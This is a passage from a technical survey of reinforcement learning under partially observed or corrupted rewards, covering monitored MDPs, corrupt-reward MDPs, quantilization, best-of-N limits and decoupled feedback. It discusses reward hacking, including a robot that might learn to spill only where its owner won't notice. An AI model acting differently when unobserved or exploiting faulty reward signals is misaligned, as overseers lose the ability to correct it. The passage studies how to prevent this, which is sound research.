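Kong and Yang tested the method on random two-step problems with 20 states and a margin of 0.05. The agent needed about 70 answers to come within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 when it picked questions at random from its records. With 100 questions, the average error was 0.05 at a margin of 0.02 and 0.005 at a margin of 0.1. These problems are tiny, and the simulated person met the assumption exactly because the researchers removed all states that violated it.

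The assumption also rules out corruption by definition. Suppose a supervisor watches a robot through a camera that can't see under the table, and nine times out of ten approves of a floor with a puddle there. The margin is large, at 0.4, so the agent needs few questions to conclude with high confidence that leaving the puddle is good. The theorem still holds, because it defines the true reward as whatever the supervisor would say most of the time.

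### Questions that separate good plans

Kong and Yang's agent tries to get every reward in its records right, even for states no sensible policy would visit. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that asks only about what helps it decide between policies. The agent keeps a probability distribution over reward functions, draws several of them and computes the best policy for each. It then picks the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, and asks the question it expects to reveal most about that difference.

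For example, suppose the two candidates are routes through a warehouse, each ten aisles long, and they share eight aisles. The shared aisles add the same amount to both routes, so the agent asks about the aisles they don't share. Querying unavoidable states was pointless for the same reason, but the reasoning applies to any states the leading candidates share.

An agent can also ask about events that haven't happened. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues present ReQueST, a method that first trains a model of how the environment behaves. The agent uses this model to make up sequences of events, and a person rates them. These include sequences the agent expects to be very good or very bad, sequences unlike any it has asked about before, and sequences on which several learned reward models disagree. A car could learn this way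 that driving off the road is bad without ever doing it. The method depends on a model that can produce realistic accidents and on correct ratings from the person.

### When seeing a reward depends on the circumstances

These methods assume that every query gets an answer. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) considers a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors. The owner is sometimes out, and the sensors don't cover the whole house. The robot gets no penalty for a spill that neither detects, but the spill is just as bad.

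One could treat the owner's reaction to a wet floor as a delayed penalty. But the water may dry before the owner comes home, and the robot might learn to spill only where the owner won't notice. Parisi and colleagues therefore treat the monitor as a separate process from the environment. A monitored Markov decision process has these parts:

- The state has an environment part, such as where the robot is, and a monitor part, such as whether the owner is home.
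- The action also has two parts, such as washing a plate and calling the owner over.
- The environment reward depends only on the environment's state and action.
- The monitor reward is usually a cost for being monitored, and the agent always sees it.
- The proxy reward is what the agent sees in place of the environment reward. It can be a number or a blank.

The agent aims to maximize the discounted sum of environment and monitor rewards, including the environment rewards it never sees. Because the environment reward doesn't depend on the monitor, a robot that was once penalized for a spill can infer that spills are also bad when the owner is out.

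The monitor can be much more complicated than a switch. Kazemipour and colleagues used these types, among others, in their experiments:

| Monitor | What the agent must do to see a reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Choose to ask | 0.2 per request |
| Button | Bump into a button to turn monitoring on | 0.2 per step while it is on |
| Experts | Call whichever of four experts is present | 0.2 for the right expert, 0.001 for a wrong one |
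| Level-up | Take the right monitor actions in sequence; a mistake resets the sequence | 0.2 per attempt |
| Random | Nothing; rewards appear by chance | None |

Active reinforcement learning corresponds to the first row. In the other rows, the agent may have to plan many steps ahead to see a single reward.

### Rewards that nobody will ever show

If the agent can eventually see every reward, it can learn the best policy, and Kazemipour and colleagues call the problem solvable. If some reward is never visible, many possible environments look identical to the agent but may have different best policies, so the problem is usually unsolvable. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, use a slightly wider definition, under which a problem is also solvable if one policy is best in all of these environments. They call a problem hopeless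 if any policy might be best, for instance because no reward is ever visible.

Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate an unsolvable problem with a choice of three directions. Going right leads to a snake, and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never find out which, even by going there. A minimax-optimal policy is the best policy assuming that every reward the agent can never see has the lowest possible value. Here, the agent assumes that left leads to a snake, so it goes up.

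In one experiment, the snake is worth −10, the gold 0.1 and the treasure 1. A pessimistic agent therefore gives up 0.9 if the treasure is there and avoids a loss of 10.1 if the snake is there instead. An agent that maximized its expected reward would go left only if it were at least 92 percent sure of the treasure. The case for pessimism would be weaker if the worst outcome were only slightly worse than the gold. Minimax-optimality does not depend on how likely the worst case is, so a robot that follows it may avoid a harmless room forever because the room has no sensor.

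### Learning to look, then learning to act

Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, extends model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus (MBIE-EB). MBIE-EB estimates the reward and consequences of each action and adds a bonus of β/√N to the estimated reward, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action and β is a constant. It then plans as if these inflated rewards were correct. An action tried 4 times gets a bonus of β/2, and one tried 100 times gets β/10.

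The new algorithm gives separate bonuses for the environment reward, the monitor reward and the consequences of the joint action. For the environment reward, it counts only the times the agent saw that reward. The robot can therefore combine everything it has seen about washing plates, whichever expert was present.

These bonuses alone would fail in an unsolvable problem. If the agent never sees the reward for an environment action, the count stays at zero and the bonus never shrinks, so the agent keeps going back. The algorithm therefore assigns the lowest possible reward to any environment action whose reward the agent has never seen.

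But this makes the agent give up too early. Suppose a reward is visible on 5 percent of visits. After one visit the agent has most likely seen nothing, so it assumes the worst and stays away. The algorithm corrects for this with separate episodes in which the agent's only aim is to see rewards it hasn't yet seen. In these "observe" episodes, it earns a made-up reward equal to an upper limit on the chance that the next try will succeed. After n failures this limit is

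1 − e^(−b/n)

where b is a constant that sets how cautious the limit is, plus a bonus for joint actions it has rarely tried. With b = 3, the limit is 95 percent after one failure, 26 percent after ten and 3 percent after a hundred. The agent therefore tries many times before it gives up. Once it has seen the reward, this term disappears.

In the remaining "optimize" episodes, the agent pursues actual reward and is pessimistic about whatever it still hasn't seen. The theory puts all observe episodes at the start, but in the experiments their number grew with the logarithm of the number of episodes so far. With the published settings, the schedule makes nearly all of the first 1,460 episodes observe episodes, but only about 1,850 of the first 10,000.

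### How long this can take

Kazemipour and colleagues proved the first bound on how long learning takes in a monitored decision process. With high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal value at all but about

S·A·H / (ε³·(1 − γ)⁵·ρ)

time steps, up to logarithms. S and A are now the numbers of joint states and joint actions, H is the maximum length of an episode and γ is the discount factor. The new quantity is ρ, the smallest probability of seeing a reward, leaving out rewards that are never visible.

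The formula is a product of four parts:

- There are S·A combinations of state and action to learn about.
- Each of them needs about 1/(ρ·ε²·(1 − γ)⁴) visits. Small errors in the estimated rewards add up over a long run, so the estimates must be accurate to about ε·(1 − γ)². That takes one over the square of this number in visible rewards, and only a fraction ρ of visits may show one.
- In the worst case, the agent reaches a combination it still needs to learn about in only a fraction ε·(1 − γ) of episodes.
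- Each episode takes up to H steps.

If 1/ρ is smaller than S, learning where actions lead takes longer than learning the rewards, and S replaces 1/ρ in the formula. The dependence on ρ is unavoidable when rewards are rarely visible. Kazemipour and colleagues proved that even in a bandit, an agent that sees each reward with probability ρ needs on the order of 1/ρ times as many pulls as one that sees every reward.

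The bound is far too large to use as a forecast. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, and ε = 0.1, it comes to 10¹³ steps before multiplying by S, A, H and 1/ρ. It does show that the time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The theorem compares the agent with the best policy for the worst case, so it also does not bound regret. If the treasure is on the left, an agent that always takes the gold satisfies the theorem but loses 0.9 in every episode. No algorithm can rule out such losses without risking the snake.

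### Results on small grids

Kazemipour and colleagues compared Monitored MBIE-EB with Directed-E², the algorithm from *Beyond Optimism*. Directed-E² solves the coin problem by making the agent return to whichever combination of state and action it has tried least, until it has tried them all often enough. The agent therefore pushes the button, but it also visits many places that don't matter. Monitored MBIE-EB did better in 43 of the 48 combinations of environment and monitor, and about equally well in the other 5.

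The most informative test was a grid called Bottleneck, which has a snake, gold, treasure and some cells whose reward of −10 is never visible. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid those cells and reach the treasure, even when the button made the other rewards visible only 5 percent of the time. Directed-E² kept visiting those cells because it starts with random guesses about rewards and never saw anything there that could correct them. The starting guesses explain part of this failure, since Directed-E² also eventually reaches the minimax-optimal policy if they are pessimistic, though more slowly than Monitored MBIE-EB.

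When the researchers removed pessimism from their algorithm, the agent visited the invisible cells endlessly. When they kept pessimism but removed the observe episodes, the agent did well if monitoring always worked and failed if it worked only 5 percent of the time. In that 5 percent setting, an agent that knew in advance how the monitor works needed 30 percent fewer steps on average. All of these environments are small enough to keep a count for every state and action, and the researchers tuned the constants by hand for each one.

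### Guessing unseen rewards from similar ones

Counting is impossible in larger environments. Mohammedalamen and Bowling simulate a robot that waters eight plants in a room of 10 by 10 squares, and even this environment has more than 10²¹ states. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. One neural network, the reward model, learns to predict rewards from the ones the robot has seen, and a second network learns how to act from these predictions.

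In the simplest test, the robot could take a 0.2 penalty to see its reward. With the reward model, it soon stopped doing so and came close to the best possible result. A robot that treated blank rewards as zeros kept taking the penalty throughout, because it valued watering a dry plant at 0.8 with monitoring and at zero without it. A third robot, which discarded all experience with blank rewards, learned to take the penalty whenever it watered a plant.

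In the next experiment, the robot could see rewards only in the left half of the room. An agent that treats every state separately cannot solve this problem, because plants on the right might need different care. The robot watered plants properly in both halves, and its reward model was equally accurate in both. The robot succeeded because it assumed, correctly in this room, that plants on the right are like plants on the left.

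When the researchers put cacti in the right half, where watering one reduces the reward by 1, the robot watered them about as often as the other plants there. It had never seen a reward for a cactus, and the reward model treated cacti like the other plants even though they looked different. A strictly pessimistic agent would have left the cacti alone, but would also have let the plants on the right dry out.

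Mohammedalamen and Bowling looked for a compromise by training 500 reward models from different random starting points. In each round of planning, the robot drew 10 of them and prepared for the worst 5, or for the single worst. In the test room, the robot could see the rewards for plants and cacti on the left, while new kinds of plants grew on the right. With a single reward model, the robot watered one of the new kinds about four times per episode. The cautious versions watered it about a fifth as often and watered familiar plants slightly more. This caution works only where the models disagree, so it doesn't protect the robot when all 500 make the same wrong prediction.

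### One false reading

All these results assume that the monitor never shows a false reward. Parisi and colleagues' general model allows a monitor to alter rewards, but Monitored MBIE-EB has no defense against this, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave noisy and adversarial rewards to future work.

For example, suppose a robot spends each episode either in the kitchen, worth 0.5, or in the shower, worth −1, the lowest possible reward. The kitchen's reward is always visible. The table shows what Monitored MBIE-EB does in its optimize episodes once it has tried both. It leaves out the bonuses, which were very small in the experiments.

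| What the robot has seen in the shower | Estimate for kitchen | Estimate for shower | Where it goes | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only blanks | 0.5 | −1 | Kitchen | 0.5 |
| One false reading of 1, then only blanks | 0.5 | 1 | Shower | −1 |
| One false reading of 1, then a true one | 0.5 | 0 | Kitchen | 0.5 |

In the first row, pessimism gives the right answer. In the second, a single false reading ends the pessimism, because the algorithm assumes the worst only about rewards it has never seen. Later blanks don't restore it, since the algorithm averages only the numbers it sees. The robot therefore loses 1.5 every episode, and its regret grows linearly. Larger bonuses would make the shower look even better, because the count of visible rewards stays at 1 and the bonus never shrinks.

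A true reading would correct the estimate, as in the third row. If the shower's reward is visible on 5 percent of visits, the robot needs 20 more visits on average to get a true reading, and loses about 30 in total.

A false reading can also be too low. Suppose the shower is worth 1, but the robot's first reading there is −1. The robot now prefers the kitchen, and because the shower's reward counts as seen, it no longer earns the made-up reward for trying to see it. If the bonuses are small, the robot has little reason to go back and find the mistake.

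The robot also can't tell from its own records that the reading of 1 is false, because the records would be the same if the shower were really worth 1 and its monitor had stopped working.

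## Why can no agent learn from a reward that may be wrong anywhere?

The robot's trouble with the false reading in the shower is an example of a general problem. Everitt and colleagues proved that if any reward may be wrong in any way, no method of learning from rewards is reliable, however many rewards the agent sees.

Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, adds the corruption function to an ordinary decision process with finitely many states and rewards between 0 and 1. The agent always knows which state it is in, but it sees only the observed rewards, which may differ from the true ones. A world is one combination of true rewards, corruption and consequences of actions, and the agent knows only that its world belongs to a certain class. Its worst-case regret is the highest regret, measured in true rewards, that it could have in any world of that class.

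### Every world has a mirror image

The no-free-lunch theorem covers the class that contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Suppose the robot reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. The readings may be right, or they may be exactly the wrong way round, with a true reward of 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower. The proof extends this idea to any world:

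1. Build a mirror image of the world by replacing every true reward r with 1 − r. Adjust the corruption function so that it turns 1 − r into whatever the original function made of r.
2. Every observed reward is now the same in both worlds, so the agent behaves in the same way in both.
3. At each step, the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. If the agent expects to earn G over T steps in the original world, it expects to earn T − G in the mirror world.
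4. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the original world. The highest total in the mirror world is T − m, because the worst policy in one world is the best in the other.
5. The agent's regret is M − G in the original world and (T − m) − (T − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world. If we start from the world where M − m is largest, we get the theorem that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy can have.

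In the example with two rooms, M is T and m is 0, so no robot can guarantee an expected regret below T/2. A robot that tosses a coin to choose its room has an expected regret of exactly T/2. With more rooms, the best possible guarantee can be even worse than the theorem's lower bound. If one room in a hundred is worth 1, the others are worth 0 and every sensor always shows 0, no policy can guarantee an expected regret below 0.99 per step.

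Changing when or how often the agent queries the reward doesn't help, because every query returns the same answer in both worlds.

### Two false rewards are enough

Limiting the number of corrupt states rules out most mirror images, because a world where nearly all readings are true has a mirror image where nearly all are false. But Everitt and colleagues proved that two natural kinds of agent can still fail almost completely when only two states are corrupt.

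The environment is even designed to be easy. The agent can get from any state to any other and stay there as long as it likes. Good states are also common, since for every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. For example, at least half of the states have a true reward of at least 0.5.

The table shows a small case with five rooms. The readings are the same in all three worlds.

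| | Room A | Room B | Room C | Room D | Room E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| True reward, world 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| True reward, world 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| True reward, world 3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

An agent that maximizes observed reward settles in room E. In world 2, it earns 0.2 per step there, while room A would give it 1, so it loses 0.8 per step forever. With n rooms, the loss is 1 − 1/n per step, which comes to 0.99 for 100 rooms, even though 98 of the sensors work.

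Even an agent that knows readings can be false may prefer the worst room. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each possible world, updates these probabilities as it sees rewards, and maximizes its expected true reward. If it distrusts perfect scores and therefore prefers room D, it does well in worlds 1 and 2 but loses 0.8 per step in world 3. Once it has visited every room, it can learn nothing more, because going back produces the same five numbers. Whichever room it prefers, there is a possible world in which that room is the worst and another is worth 1.

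This result concerns the worst case, and a Bayesian agent with good starting beliefs can still do well on average. If its designers tell it that showers often short-circuit sensors, it will avoid the shower. But that protection comes from the designers' prior knowledge, and the agent can't learn from its rewards which sensors to distrust.

### Picking at random from the good states

Both agents fail because each settles on a single room, which may be corrupt. An agent can avoid this by choosing at random among many rooms that look good. Jessica Taylor proposed this method, called quantilization, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking an apple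 at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

The quantilizing agent of Everitt and colleagues explores until it has visited every state. It then randomly picks a state from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

To see how well this works, suppose that q of the S states are corrupt. Because good states are common, the list contains at least (1 − δ)·S states in the basic case. At most q of these are corrupt, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most q/((1 − δ)·S). Otherwise the agent earns at least δ per step. Its expected true reward per step is therefore at least

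δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)·S))

A high threshold δ makes the listed states better but the list shorter, which raises the chance of picking a corrupt state. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/S), and the average regret per step is then at most

1 − (1 − √(q/S))²

If 0.1 percent of the states are corrupt, √(q/S) is about 0.032 and the regret is at most about 0.06. With one corrupt room in 1,000, for example, the agent picks from at least 32 rooms that show 0.968 or more. It gives up at most 0.032 by not insisting on the best room, and has a chance of about 3 percent of ending up in the corrupt one. The protection weakens quickly as corruption spreads:

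| Share of corrupt states | Best threshold δ | Chance of picking a corrupt state, at most | Average regret per step, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 1% | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 3% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 32% | 0.53 |

The regret per step doesn't shrink over time, so total regret still grows linearly. The bound is also an average over the agent's random choice. The agent chooses only once, so in an unlucky run it stays in a corrupt room forever.

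Randomness helps here because corrupt states tend to be the ones agents prefer. Everitt and colleagues note that randomizing would not help if corrupt states were scattered at random among the states that look good.

### Why ordinary exploration gives no such protection

Many reinforcement learning agents already act at random some of the time. An epsilon-greedy agent usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. A soft-max agent can take any action, but is more likely to take those that look better.

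Everitt and colleagues show with an example why this isn't enough. One action leads to an honest state with a reward just under 1. All the other actions lead to a single corrupt state, where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. With 100 actions, a random one leads to the corrupt state 99 percent of the time, and the non-random part of both methods also favors that state. Both agents therefore miss almost all the true reward they could have earned. A quantilizing agent misses only about half, because it picks at random between the two states rather than the 100 actions.

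They also tested the agents on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles with a reward of 0.9 each, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The table gives the average true reward per step after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, used epsilon-greedy exploration. The last row gives the average true reward for choosing at random among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

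| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Soft-max Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Random choice, calculated | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizing agents did roughly as well as the calculation predicts. With one goal tile, the agents with the two higher thresholds did far worse, and Everitt and colleagues don't explain why. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.45. The regret bound doesn't apply to this grid, because most of its tiles are poor.

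### When the agent can't stay in one place

Outside such toy problems, an agent usually has to keep moving to earn rewards, so it must choose between policies. Picking at random from the policies with high observed reward doesn't work, because they may all get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the policies to get their reward from separate groups of states, and the agent favors policies whose reward comes from many states.

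The resulting bound is often weak. If a policy loops through four states and only two of them give a reward, its average reward is at most 0.5, so the bound on regret can't fall below 0.5 even if nothing is corrupt. The agent would also have to evaluate every fixed policy, which is impractical. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) showed that a related version can be computed in polynomial time if the agent already knows how the environment works and discounts future rewards.

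Quantilization also depends on the distribution the robot samples from. If the designers divide the shower into 1,000 separate positions, a robot that picks uniformly among states will end up there far more often. The method needs a distribution that someone has reason to trust, and *Embedded Agency* raises finding one as an open problem.

One candidate is human behavior. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) studied agents that imitate the top fraction f of human demonstrations, ranked by observed reward. No behavior becomes more than 1/f times as common as it was among the demonstrators. With f = 0.1, something people do once in 1,000 attempts happens at most once in 100. If the demonstrations' average hidden loss is k, the agent's is at most k/f.

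This is the best possible guarantee if observed rewards can be too high but never too low. Carey proved that if they can also be too low, either plain imitation or plain maximization has a better guarantee. In tests on three simulated tasks, quantilizing agents got more true reward than agents that maximized observed reward. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizing agents did somewhat worse in two tasks and clearly better in the third, where Carey rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward and the maximizing agent fell over.

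### Limits on optimization in later work

The same trade-off appears when a language model writes N answers and returns the one that a learned reward model scores highest. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that this method gets worse once N is too large, because it increasingly selects answers that the reward model overrates.

They also proved a limit for any selection method. Let ε² be the average squared error of the reward model on the language model's ordinary answers. Let K measure how rare good answers are, so that K is 100 if the ideal answer appears once in 100 attempts. In the worst case, regret is at least

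¼·√(K·ε²)

when K is at least 16. With a typical error of 0.1 and K = 100, this is 0.25. The loss can be larger than the typical error because all of the error may fall on the rare answers that matter. Their own method penalizes answers that become much more likely than they were in the original model, and it doesn't get worse as N grows. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, counted how often an answer wins a comparison, instead of its average reward. By that measure, picking the best of N is optimal if N is well chosen, but too large an N still does harm.

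The form of the penalty matters. A common one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely each outcome has become. Raising a one-in-a-million outcome to 1 percent adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence, whereas a quantilizing agent with f = 0.1 could raise it to at most one in 100,000. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

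Any uniform limit on optimization also reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects optimizing less hard as a safety measure, arguing that it would restrict the agent's planning everywhere and make it perform too poorly.

### Finding false rewards that stand out

An agent can do better than choose at random if false rewards look different from true ones. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that true rewards change gradually from state to state, while corrupt ones stick out as spikes. The designers supply a distance between states, and the true rewards of two states never differ by more than that distance. Two states conflict if their observed rewards differ by more than the distance between them.

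The algorithm sorts the states by number of conflicts, from most to fewest. It goes down the list and marks a state as corrupt if it still conflicts with any unmarked state. It stops at the first state that doesn't.

The proof needs every corrupt state to have more conflicts with honest states than any honest state has in total. All corrupt states then come first in the list. Once the algorithm has marked them, no conflicts remain, because honest states never conflict with one another.

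In one test, the true reward on a 5 × 5 grid fell from 10 at the goal to 6 at the far edges, but two corners with a true reward of 6 showed 11. Each of these corners conflicted with at least seven uncorrupted tiles, while no uncorrupted tile conflicted with more than two others. An agent with a detection algorithm found the corners and replaced each one's reward with the lowest value consistent with the uncorrupted tiles, which here was the correct value of 6. This agent earned a true total of 64 per episode, the best possible, but needed 1.8 times as many episodes as an agent that saw the true rewards. A standard agent went straight to a corner and earned 48.

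If some optimal policy avoids all corrupt states, this method finds an optimal policy, so unlike quantilization it can reduce the regret per step to zero. It also succeeded on a second grid where the best route led through corrupt tiles, but needed 2.1 times as many episodes.

The assumption is strong, however. If a sensor's error grows gradually across a room, neighboring readings agree and none looks wrong. Readings from a group of corrupt states can also make one another look correct. And if the true reward changes suddenly, as at the edge of a cliff, the algorithm may discard a correct warning. The designers must know enough about the true reward to choose a distance that fits it.

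Even where the agent can't avoid corrupt states, the rewards in uncorrupted states limit the possible true rewards in the corrupt ones. In the grid, the true reward in each corrupt corner must be between 6 and 7. Mancuso and colleagues suggest that an agent could use the width of these ranges to decide which state to ask a supervisor about, but they didn't test this.

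## What changes when a state's reward can be observed from other states?

An agent can detect false rewards as outliers only if its designers know how true rewards vary from state to state. This knowledge isn't needed if the agent can observe the same state's reward from several states.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can observe a state's reward only from that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. For example, a robot gets evidence about the reward for standing in the shower only while it is standing there.

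### Why choosing when to ask doesn't help

Suppose one robot sees its reward at every step, while another in the same house decides at each step whether to ask for it. The first robot can copy the second exactly by ignoring every reward the second would not have asked for. So as long as asking doesn't change the answers, the first robot can achieve any protection against false rewards that the second can. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to both robots.

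Choosing when to query the reward does not by itself make a robot more robust to a faulty sensor, even if the sensor works on some days and fails on others. A robot that gets every reading also gets those from the good days. The selective robot may save a lot in fees, but it only buys a subset of the same readings.

### Readings from other rooms

With decoupled feedback, the agent receives the name of a randomly drawn state and a reward reading, possibly blank, for that state at each step. An observation graph has an arrow from one state to another if an agent in the first can observe the reward of the second. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every arrow leads from a state back to itself.

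Everitt and colleagues assume that errors depend on the state the agent is in when it receives a reading. In an honest state, every reading is correct or blank, whichever state it describes, while in a corrupt state any reading may be wrong. This assumption fits a robot whose faulty sensor garbles any message it receives in a particular room.

Take the five rooms from the previous section, in the world where room A is really worth 1.0 and room E only 0.2. Rooms A and E are corrupt, and in the worst case both give the same false picture:

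| Where the robot is | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C | Reading for D | Reading for E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A (corrupt) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Room B | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Room C | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Room D | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Room E (corrupt) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

An ordinary agent sees each room's reward only from inside that room. These readings form the diagonal of the table and rise from 0.2 in room A to 1.0 in room E, so the agent settles in E, the worst room. With decoupled feedback, the agent eventually sees the whole table. If it knows that at most two rooms are corrupt, it can conclude that room A is worth 1.0, because it gets that reading from three different rooms and at least one of them must be uncorrupted.

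### Two conditions that are enough

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn all the true rewards if each state meets at least one of two conditions:

- **Safe state:** the agent can observe the state's reward from a state that the designers know to be honest.
- **Majority:** the agent can observe the state's reward from more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt states.

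A single reading from a safe state is enough to determine the observed state's true reward. Under the majority condition, the agent has at least 2q + 1 readings, of which at most q are wrong. The remaining q + 1 or more are correct and therefore identical, so the true reward is always the most common reading.

If the agent can observe every state's reward from every other state, the majority condition allows almost half of all states to be corrupt. Quantilization, which relies on ordinary feedback, guarantees only that average regret is at most 0.53 per step when a tenth of the states are corrupt.

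The majority condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the paper's smallest example shows. That example has two states, a kitchen and a shower, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt.

| Feedback | Readings in the kitchen | Readings in the shower | Possible true rewards (kitchen, shower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Kitchen 0 | Shower 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
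| Decoupled | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, either reading could be false, so the robot can rule out only that both are. With decoupled feedback, the two rooms give the same readings, and any other pair of true rewards would mean that both rooms are corrupt, which the robot can rule out. When q = 1, the majority condition would require three observers, but two that agree are enough.

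More generally, q + 1 matching readings from different states always determine a state's true reward, because at most q states are corrupt. Having 2q + 1 observing states guarantees such a match, but with fewer there may not be one. For example, if the shower's reward read as 0 from the kitchen and 1 from the shower itself, the robot would know that one of the two rooms was corrupt, but not which.

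In a larger house, disagreement between readings can still reveal which room is corrupt. Suppose at most one room is corrupt, and the robot reads the hallway's reward as 0.5 from two rooms but as 0.9 from the shower. The shower must be the corrupt room, so a single reading from any other room is now reliable. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could identify and exclude corrupt states this way, which would slightly weaken the conditions it needs.

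### How long learning takes

The learnability theorem also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. The diameter D is the longest expected travel time between two states when the agent takes the best route. In the proof, the agent wanders at random until it has observed every state's reward from every state that shows it:

1. On the best route to a given state, the agent arrives within 2D steps with a probability of at least 1/2, because the expected time is at most D.
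2. An agent that picks among A actions at random makes the same 2D choices with probability 1/A^(2D). It therefore takes at most 4D·A^(2D) steps on average to get there.
3. Each visit gives a reading for a particular one of the S states with probability 1/S, so the agent needs S visits on average to get that reading.
4. There are S² combinations of where the agent is and which state the reading concerns. The total is at most

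4D·A^(2D)·S³

With a diameter of 5, four actions and 25 states, this comes to 20 × 1,048,576 × 15,625, or about 3 × 10¹¹ steps. That would take about ten years at a thousand steps per second, so although the theorem proves that learning is possible, it doesn't guarantee that learning is practical.

Almost all of this time comes from the random walk. An agent that knew how to get from one state to another could return to any state in about 6 steps on average. It would need about 95 visits to each state to collect all 25 readings there, or roughly 14,000 steps in total. If it could also choose which state's reward to ask about, it would need far fewer steps. With at most two corrupt states, it could visit just three states and ask about all 25 in each. If the answers matched, those 75 queries would be enough. However, the basic model doesn't let the agent choose its queries.

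Later work has studied how observing other states speeds up learning when every observation is accurate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2020), each step can also show the agent what other actions in other states would have led to. If the states fall into groups whose members reveal one another's results, the quantities that describe the graph depend on the number of groups rather than the number of states. With 25 states in five groups and four actions, they equal 20, compared with 100 combinations of state and action. But an agent that uses one such observation instead of visiting the state relies on that observation being accurate. To guard against q corrupt states, it needs at least q + 1 readings of each reward, which reduces the speedup.

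### From true rewards to low regret

In the five rooms from the previous section, a Bayesian agent that maximized its expected true reward could still lose 0.8 per step forever. Everitt and colleagues proved that the same kind of agent has sublinear regret with decoupled feedback if every state meets one of the two conditions.

The proof compares it with a simpler agent, which explores until it knows all the true rewards and then runs UCRL2, a standard optimistic learning algorithm. Over T steps, the simpler agent's regret is at most

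N + k·D·S·√(T·A·log T) + √T

where N is the exploration time from the previous formula and k is a constant. The last term covers the small chance that UCRL2 fails. N doesn't depend on T, and the other terms grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per step goes to zero.

If the Bayesian agent kept losing a fixed amount per step in one of the worlds it considers possible, its expected loss, averaged over all those worlds, would grow linearly and eventually exceed that of the simpler agent. This is impossible, because the Bayesian agent by definition does at least as well on average as any other. The argument requires that the agent initially gives the real world a positive probability, however small.

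### Which kinds of feedback qualify

Everitt and colleagues apply the conditions to three ways of teaching an agent what people want. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers the true reward from the actions of a person who knows it. An agent can also learn values from stories, such as novels, films and news reports. In a form of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a supervisor occasionally evaluates a situation with great care.

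| Source of feedback | Where the agent can observe a state's reward | Does it meet a condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | Only in that state | Only if no state is corrupt |
| Watching a person act | In states from which that state is a few steps away | Often not, because there are too few observers |
| Stories | Wherever the agent can hear a story | Majority, if most of these places are honest |
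| Careful evaluation | For example, back in the laboratory | Safe state, if the laboratory is secure |

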